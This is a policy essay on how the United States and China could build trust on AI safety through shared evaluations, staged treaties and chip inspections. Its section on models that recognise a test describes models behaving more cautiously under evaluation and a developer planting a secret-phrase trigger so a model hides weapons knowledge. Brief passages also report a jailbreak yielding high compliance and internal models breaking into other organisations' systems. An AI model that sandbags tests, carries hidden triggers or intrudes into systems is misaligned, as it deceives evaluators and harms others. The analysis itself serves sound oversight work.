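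The rule is sensible but hard to apply with precision, because safety and capability have no common unit. A technique might cut a model's harmful answers by 25% and improve its general abilities by 2%. If that 2% were mostly an improvement at designing viruses, sharing the technique could still do more harm than good. The state that owns it has to make this judgment beforehand, because it cannot take the technique back once it has shared it.

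Governments can reduce the risk by leaving out the most dangerous details. They could share the design of a biology test without its questions, or the questions without the answers. Cybersecurity tests can use software flaws that engineers have already fixed. Sharing too much by mistake may also do less harm as Chinese and American models become closer in ability, because each country has less to gain by copying the other's tests. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October 2026 that the best Chinese models were only about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from about 15% early in the year (China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026)).

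Sheehan's rule also explains why sharing methods is a poor test of good faith. A state that follows the rule shares only what it would want its rival to have, whatever the rival's intentions. An exploitative state would share the same methods, because it too would be safer if its rival's models stayed under control.

### Flattering results

Results can reveal more, but a state that chooses which ones to share can pick those that make it look careful. Suppose that three in ten new models have a dangerous ability. A trustworthy state reports every result, while an exploitative one admits only a tenth of the bad ones. The trustworthy state will then report good results for 70% of its new models, and the exploitative state will claim them for 97%.

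If prior trust is 0.40, a reassuring report should therefore lower it to 0.32. An alarming report should raise it to 0.87, because an exploitative state would rarely send one. A government trying to judge the other side's good faith should pay most attention to results that side would have preferred to hide.

However, publishing an alarming result can also be a way of boasting. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software and that it would not release the model publicly. Anthropic was warning the world about a danger, but also showing how capable its model was. An exploitative state might publish a similar result to intimidate its rival.

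The two sides could limit this kind of selection by agreeing in advance which models to test and which tests to use, then exchanging every result. A missing result would be easy to notice, but a state could still keep its most worrying model off the list.

### Models that recognise a test

Even an honest result can be wrong if the model notices signs that it is in a test, such as an artificial task or a suspiciously simple computer system, and behaves more cautiously than it would in ordinary use. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Sheehan said American and Chinese experts could usefully discuss this problem and how to build test environments that can contain a model, China Daily reported.

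Developers can deliberately make a model seem less dangerous in tests than it is. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them. A state could similarly train a model to fail questions about weapons unless the user enters a secret phrase, so that it appears harmless to foreign testers.

If a model passes a test and later does something dangerous, a rival will struggle to tell whether the developer cheated or the model behaved differently under testing without the developer's knowledge. Testers can reduce this problem by making tests look like ordinary work. They can also study the model's internal activity or retrain a copy to bring out hidden abilities, but both require the model's weights. Both governments need better methods whatever they think of each other, so cooperating on them can build skill but is a poor way to judge intentions.

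### Open and closed models

How easily a result can be checked depends mostly on how the developer releases its model. Anyone can download the weights of an open model. A closed model stays on the developer's computers, and users can only send it questions. China's models are almost all open, according to MacCarthy and Schonander, while the leading American laboratories keep their strongest models closed.

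The United States can therefore retest most Chinese models without asking. In September 2025 the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, one of the models complied with 94% of clearly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

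China has no equivalent way to check a claim about a closed American model. It could test the public version, but that version may have extra safeguards or otherwise differ from the one tested before release. To check a pre-release result, Chinese experts would need special access from an American company. An agreement with identical duties for both countries would therefore burden the American laboratories more.

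They are unlikely to accept it soon. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic's chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and a related model, Fable. It later lifted the restriction on Fable, but in July it still limited the most capable version of Mythos to approved American users. Companies also worry about distillation (training a model on another model's answers), because a tester who can ask enough questions can collect the answers needed to train a copy.

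A neutral institute could run the tests and send both governments only the scores. The American company would not have to give Chinese experts direct access, and China would not have to show the company its questions. Both sides would have to trust the institute to protect their secrets. Singapore's institute might be a candidate, since it has helped lead joint exercises.

An honest report about an open model would be weak evidence of good faith because others can test the model themselves, just as they can check a declared data centre against satellite photographs. Reports about models that Chinese laboratories have not yet released would be more informative and a fairer match for reports about closed American models.

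### Which kind of sharing could test good faith

Sharing evaluation methods mainly builds skill. Sheehan argues that technical talks can show whether the other side understands a risk and has worked on it seriously, but distinguishes this from confidence in its intentions. Joint tests of public models would also give the two sides practice in working together. If one team withheld its findings or refused to explain its scoring, the other would have some reason to doubt its good faith. Full cooperation would be only weak evidence of good faith, because it requires giving up very little.

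These steps are still worth taking first because they make later evidence easier to interpret. The network's first exercise showed that small changes in method can alter a score. Without agreed methods, a government that retested a model and got a different score could not tell whether its rival had lied or used different settings.

Access to unreleased models could be a strong signal of good faith, but it is probably too large a first step. Even a trustworthy government might refuse to let a rival's experts question a model that could find flaws in that government's military software. Former American officials who have negotiated with China are cautious even about smaller steps. For *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven of them, along with six people involved in unofficial AI talks, to rate twelve possible topics for an official dialogue. The former officials gave only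 two a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk and using AI to repair flaws in open-source software. The group was small and came largely from Kimmel's contacts. Kimmel recommends starting with information sharing that demands little of either side, then increasing technical cooperation.

The most promising test of good faith is to exchange evaluation results before a model is released and check them afterwards. Each government would report how a forthcoming model did on a few agreed tests and any dangerous abilities the testers found. After the release, the other government would repeat the tests, either by downloading the model if it was open or through a neutral institute if it was closed. Each government would have to make its claims before the other could check them, and neither would have to hand over an unreleased model.

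Several accurate reports would be good evidence that a government was honest about the models its companies intended to sell. They would be much weaker evidence that it was honest about models built for its armed forces or intelligence agencies, which it might never release and its rival might never get to test.

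## Plans for a staged AI agreement, and the case against them

Incident reports, declarations of chips and shared evaluations could each serve as an early step, but a phased agreement also needs rules about what comes next and when. The fullest published sequence is in an appendix to the MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Its six stages run from a joint declaration to the safe development of superintelligence, but it sets no conditions for moving from one stage to the next. Two shorter American accounts mostly cover the early stages. Critics object that AI will advance too fast for phases, that a country intending to cheat could comply until it is ahead, or that the United States should not sign any agreement.

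### The six stages

| Stage | What the United States and China would do |
|---|---|
| 1. Foundation | Issue a joint declaration by their leaders, promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI, and make limited declarations about chips |
| 2. Communication | Set up secure channels, exchange confidential disclosures every year, and give notice of large training runs and releases |
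| 3. Commitments and tests | Negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used |
| 4. Binding agreement | Ban the largest training runs, monitor chips and restrict some research |
| 5. Safety research | Work out how to control superintelligence and prevent its misuse |
| 6. Safe development | Put the solutions into practice and develop superintelligence |

In stage one, states would promise not to attack power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. A state planning such an attack could still sign, and the victim might struggle to prove who was responsible.

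Stage two would reveal more through yearly disclosures, in which each country would describe the purpose and abilities of its most consequential AI systems, the hardware they run on, and the locations and capacities of its data centres. The disclosures would leave out model weights and algorithms. Like the Helsinki rule on notice of military exercises, advance notice of training runs would come without inspections.

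The United States and China have not followed this order. Their incident channel belongs to stage two, but its published terms include no promise about cyberattacks on infrastructure.

The largest sacrifice comes in stage four, when the full agreement first bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues introduce stage three as a move to "verified limitations", but the measures they list for it are negotiations, technical tests and unspecified safety commitments. Schelling's instalments protected each party because they were equal. Under this plan, each country makes almost all its significant concessions at once, after three stages in which neither has to stop building more powerful models.

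### What would open the next stage?

Scher and colleagues give no dates or conditions for moving from one stage to the next. They call the sequence "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation" and write elsewhere in the draft that countries could take larger steps as political will increases.

Political will is a poor substitute for a set condition that countries must meet before moving to the next stage. It might grow because both countries kept their early promises, but it might also grow because an accident frightened them. If an accident was the reason, they would enter a binding agreement knowing no more about each other than before.

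The draft does suggest conditions for eventually lifting the ban, including strong controls on misuse and a multi-year record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). These conditions, which would fall between the last two stages, are the closest the draft comes to a gate. But they measure scientific and political progress rather than whether either country has complied.

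### Two more modest plans

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposed five results for the September talks. "Pacing the frontier" means deliberately moderating the speed of AI development. The governments achieved roughly one and a half of the five:

| Proposed result | Position after the September summit |
|---|---|
| An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns | Agreed, without published operating rules |
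| A shared definition of a "genuine security threat" | None published |
| A regular working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting | A further round of general talks set for November |
| A joint declaration that research on alignment and control should be public | None in the published texts |
| A joint statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control of AI | Separate texts, with no such statement |

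The Center for American Progress argues that the two countries need only mutual self-interest, not trust. It also thinks the United States might benefit from publishing safety research even if China did not reciprocate, because Chinese developers could use it to make their models safer. Like shared test methods, publishing would therefore reveal little about either government's good faith.

The second proposal could work as a trigger for later phases. If the two governments agreed on what counts as a genuine threat, they could agree to slow development when one appeared. This trigger would depend on the danger rather than on either country's compliance record, so it might require them to act together before they had any reason to trust each other.

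Asia Society predicts that the dialogue will take at least one to two years and produce a layered arrangement. Experts would discuss evaluation, security officials and diplomats would oversee them, and the two governments would agree on narrow confidence-building measures. These measures would begin with cybersecurity and the misuse of biology and, in the most optimistic case, extend to loss of control and self-improving AI systems. The layers would operate side by side, so the prediction describes the institutions that a sequence of phases would need more than the sequence itself.

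Those institutions affect how each side should interpret the other's failures. In April 2026 the White House pushed out the new head of the government's AI testing centre after four days in the job. In June officials reportedly told the centre to temporarily stop publishing evaluations. If the United States had owed China those evaluations under an agreement, China could easily have mistaken an internal US dispute for bad faith.

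### A calculation with three gates

A plan with gates could build trust even from a low starting point, provided that the later steps were hard enough for an exploitative state. Suppose prior trust is 0.30 and the two countries must pass three gates. The steps and percentages below are invented:

| Step required | Trustworthy states that comply | Exploitative states that comply | Trust after compliance | Trust after a breach |
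|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff a channel and answer test messages | 95% | 85% | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| Declare all large data centres and admit inspectors | 90% | 50% | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Accept a temporary limit on training, with checks on chips | 85% | 20% | 0.79 | 0.14 |

Of 1,000 possible rival states, 300 are trustworthy and 700 are exploitative. At the first gate, 285 trustworthy states and 595 exploitative ones comply, so trust, the share of complying states that are trustworthy, rises only from 0.30 to 0.32 (285 of 880). About 257 trustworthy and 298 exploitative states remain after the second gate. After the third, about 218 and 60 remain, which raises trust to 0.79 (218 of 278).

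Most of the increase comes from the last gate. Without the first gate, the final figure would fall only to 0.77. The first step might still be worth taking for practice or to prevent accidents, but the countries should not delay the second for years while they build a perfect record on the first.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so that among states of the same type, those that passed one gate are no more likely than the others to pass the next. This probably overstates the final level of trust. The exploitative states that pass an easy gate may be the patient ones, which would pass a hard gate too. In the extreme case, every state that would pass the third gate would also have passed the two easier ones, and trust would end at 0.65, the same as if the third gate had been the only one.

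Gates also stop trustworthy states, which pass all three only 73% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85). If the two countries' failures are independent, a pair of trustworthy states will both pass only 53% of the time. An agreement should therefore give a country some way to correct a failure before the process stops, such as 90 days to explain a missing chip or repeat an inspection.

For example, the second gate could require that both countries' declared data centres pass random inspections for 12 months and that a joint technical body accept an explanation for every discrepancy. The third step would fill the gap in the MIRI sequence between talking about limits and accepting permanent ones. A country would give something up under a six-month limit, but it would lose much less than under a permanent ban if its rival turned out to be cheating.

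### What China asks for first

China has described its own conditions for the coming talks. On 30 August 2026, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, published a post that made two demands, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). Before any "substantive" discussions, the United States had to prove that its own AI companies were subject to the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits. The two countries also had to jointly draw the line between real security threats and ordinary technological competition.

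The post by Yuyuan Tantian (2026) was largely an attack on Anthropic. It cited a warning from China's industry ministry that Claude Code, the company's programming tool, could send users' location and identity data to remote servers without their consent. The demand for audits therefore concerned privacy and surveillance as well as the catastrophic risks that American experts usually have in mind.

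The Center for American Progress replies that the United States has already met most of the first demand. The government restricted the release of some American models but not Chinese open models, and state attorneys general opened investigations into OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in. An Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced developers from January 2028.

This reply is only partly convincing. The federal scheme for reviewing models is secret, so China cannot see which rules bind American companies, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away. It is also not clear that the demand holds China to the same standard, since China's rules for advanced models do not require regular red-teaming, as Zhang Linghan points out.

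Binding American companies first could still be a sensible opening step. Like other domestic reforms, it would expose the United States to little risk from China, but it would be weak evidence of how the United States would treat China.

China did not insist that its conditions be fully met before meeting, since its officials attended the talks three weeks later. The post may have been a bargaining position, or Beijing may not have regarded that first meeting as substantive. Two days after the summit agreement, a foreign ministry spokesman said China was willing to continue the dialogue on the basis of "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". The spokesman also said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI worldwide, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). *China is ready to address AI risks, just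 not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) describes the underlying aim as an equal seat when countries set standards.

Some Chinese proposals would suit a phased agreement. Xiao recommends starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies and building them into a fuller crisis system later. Xiao sees misuse by terrorists and criminals as the most promising subject for early cooperation, but suggests that goodwill may be easiest to show on protecting children. The Center for American Progress cites a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of seriously harmful capabilities, which would be a much harder step. But Xiao acknowledges that Beijing has not published a clear agenda, so it is hard to tell which of these ideas the government would accept.

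### Will AI outrun the phases?

The summer of 2026 illustrates the difference in speed. In May, the American and Chinese leaders agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that internal models had broken into other organisations' systems. Both companies paused training, strengthened their safeguards and largely resumed training before the two governments' delegations met on 20 September.

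Delay also weakens the eventual limits. If the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling by a factor of three each year, and the first three stages take three years, a training run at the treaty's limit could then produce a model that would take 27 times as much computation to train today. The limit would need to be 27 times lower to have the same effect. A single discovery can also speed up this decline. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of progress at the usual rate.

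Scher and colleagues make much of the case for imposing strict limits all at once. They argue that limits on computing power alone would leave developers free to improve their algorithms. They also want a ban to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model, because once one exists, governments would have to control both how people run it and how developers train new ones, which would be much more intrusive.

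These are strong reasons to act early, but an immediate ban has serious problems. Until engineers develop reliable checks on data-centre computations, which Harack and colleagues put about five years away, a ban would depend on inspectors with continuous access to the chips. Kydd's model also predicts that even a trustworthy state might refuse so large a first step. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their full agreement does not exist, and they include the stages so that countries can start on something now.

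Governments could save time by overlapping the phases, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the INF Treaty. Two countries could trace chips and develop inspection equipment while still negotiating a limit on training. The MIRI draft would also let a technical body revise the limits quickly, subject to a veto by a council led by the United States and China.

An agreement could also include an emergency clause that moves both countries directly to a temporary limit if a danger they have agreed on appears. They would lose the information that the skipped phases might have provided. That loss could be acceptable, but the clause would be useful only if they had prepared the inspections beforehand.

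### A cheat that complies until it leads

An exploitative government could pass every gate while it was behind or level with its rivals, then break the agreement once it neared a decisive advantage. In a post defending the proposed treaty, MIRI considers a state that thinks it can reach superintelligence before others can stop it and so decides to "dash for the finish line".

The prospect of such a prize would make the gates much less informative. If it led 80% rather than 20% of exploitative states to pass the third gate, trust would end at 0.48, hardly higher than after the second gate, instead of 0.79. The problem resembles the one Yoder describes for rising powers.

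This danger is smaller during the first three stages of the MIRI sequence, because neither country has given up the right to train powerful models and an honest one does not fall behind by taking part. It might still relax its own efforts too early or disclose something useful to the other country. The danger rises sharply in stage four, when an honest country halts but a cheating one may continue.

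MIRI's main reply is that countries should make a dash difficult instead of relying on good intentions. Members would control the supply of chips, watch large clusters and share intelligence. They could respond to a violation with sanctions, then sabotage, and, as a last resort, military force. A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters during that time.

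These measures would work best against a country with few chips. They would be less reliable against the United States or China, which could ignore the notice period and would be dangerous to attack. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger option, in which each country installs a switch in the other's data centres that could permanently shut them down. Both would then have less to gain from breaking the agreement, whatever their intentions. But each would have to trust that the other would not use the switch during an unrelated crisis, such as one over Taiwan.

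Whether leaders are tempted to cheat depends largely on what they believe about superintelligence. Scher and colleagues think that anyone who built it with present methods would probably lose control of it, with fatal results for everyone. A leader who believed that would see nothing to gain by cheating, and would act like a trustworthy one even if they were hostile in other matters. The temptation exists mainly for leaders who expect to stay in control. States might therefore learn more from the early phases about how seriously a rival takes the danger than about its general honesty.

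### Easy steps in place of hard ones

Two governments could hold a dialogue every year, call it constructive and never move on to limits. The leaders would get credit for cooperating while their companies carried on as before. The Phase One trade deal shows that a first phase can end without a second, even when both sides have said there will be one.

Some supporters of the dialogue would not consider this a failure, because they do not want the dialogue to lead to a treaty. MacCarthy and Schonander describe it as a regular exchange of information in which the two sides do not trade concessions. They think the two sides might eventually discuss limits on releasing models, after confidence-building has restored some trust. They contrast this with the view of Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, who wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development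 and modest ones on America's.

The objection is strongest when an easy step uses up political effort that could have gone to a harder one. There is little sign of that here, since neither government seems ready to accept limits on training.

Negotiators can reduce the risk that an agreement stalls at its first phase by setting a date for review. The agreement might require both governments to decide after a year whether to begin declaring data centres, and to publish their reasons if they refuse. They could still refuse, but people would notice if they let the matter drop.

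### Bargaining over chips

Either government could use the talks to get something it wants for reasons other than safety. China wants the United States to relax export controls on advanced chips, and might offer safety measures in exchange. The United States could present limits on Chinese models as safety measures when its real aim is to stay ahead. MacCarthy and Schonander warn against using the dialogue to press China to give up open models, because China would see this as an attack on its competitiveness.

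The setting makes such bargaining more likely. The AI exchanges in September took place during consultations on economic and trade issues, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). On 16 November, the US Commerce Department issued a new rule requiring export licences for advanced chips shipped to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, from which American officials think chips may be diverted to China. Data centres anywhere will also need a licence to supply companies based in China with large amounts of computing power from advanced chips, according to *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026).

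The rule came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reported the foreign ministry's complaint that the rule ran counter to the two sides' common understandings. In September, Xiao had urged both governments not to impose new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. But the published terms of the AI agreement do not mention export controls, so the rule is not evidence that the United States broke its word on AI.

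Sheehan argues that a safety measure adopted as a half-hearted concession will not work, because making AI safe takes sustained effort by people who want to succeed. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if Chinese officials are interested only in chips.

That argument applies better to research and testing, which a reluctant government can do badly without anyone being able to prove it, than to measures that inspectors can check. If a country admits inspectors to its data centres only so that it can buy more chips, its rival would learn little about its good faith, but the inspections could still be worth having. Iran accepted the 2013 limits largely for money, and the IAEA could confirm that it kept to them.

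### Talking without signing

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published shortly before the May 2026 summit, supports talks but opposes any formal agreement. It warns that productive talks can drift into binding limits, which is the progression a staged plan is meant to produce.

The argument rests on two historical cases in which the countries that kept their promises ended up worse off than the one that did not. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleships of five powers. When Japan withdrew in 1934 and began building without limits, the others had already spent years fitting their navies to the treaty. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history.

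The R Street Institute expects AI to have both problems, because nobody can measure AI capability as inspectors once measured the tonnage of ships, and a lawful research programme looks the same as an unlawful one. This is a fair description of research on algorithms but too pessimistic about large training runs, which need thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The biological convention has no inspections, so it is also a poor guide to an agreement that includes them.

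The naval case is harder to answer, because Japan left openly and better inspections would not have helped. It suggests that each phase should be short and that every country should keep the ability to restart a banned programme if another leaves. But a country that can restart quickly can also cheat more easily, and its rivals will find its restraint less reassuring.

### Safety in parallel

Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which the United States and China would each make its own systems safer, whatever the other did, because doing so protected its own security. They would share some methods for finding and reducing dangers, and each would learn how the other approached safety. This plan does not need a gate or a test of good faith, and Sheehan regards a binding agreement as a bonus.

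This approach does not require trust, because the talks would test the other side's understanding of the risks, not its intentions. If leaders' beliefs about the danger affect how tempted they are to cheat, the results would also help a government decide whether to attempt a larger agreement.

Parallel action is enough for measures that a country would want even if its rival did nothing, such as securing its laboratories or testing models before release, but not for measures that it will take only if its rival does too. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described this difficulty on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up only about six months into an American halt, and Chinese models have moved closer since then.

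Sheehan accepts that the approach may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. They would be better prepared if they had used the time to develop inspections and trace their chips. Experts who had spent two years comparing safety tests would know each other's methods, but their governments would still have no record of how either government acted when it had promised to hold back.
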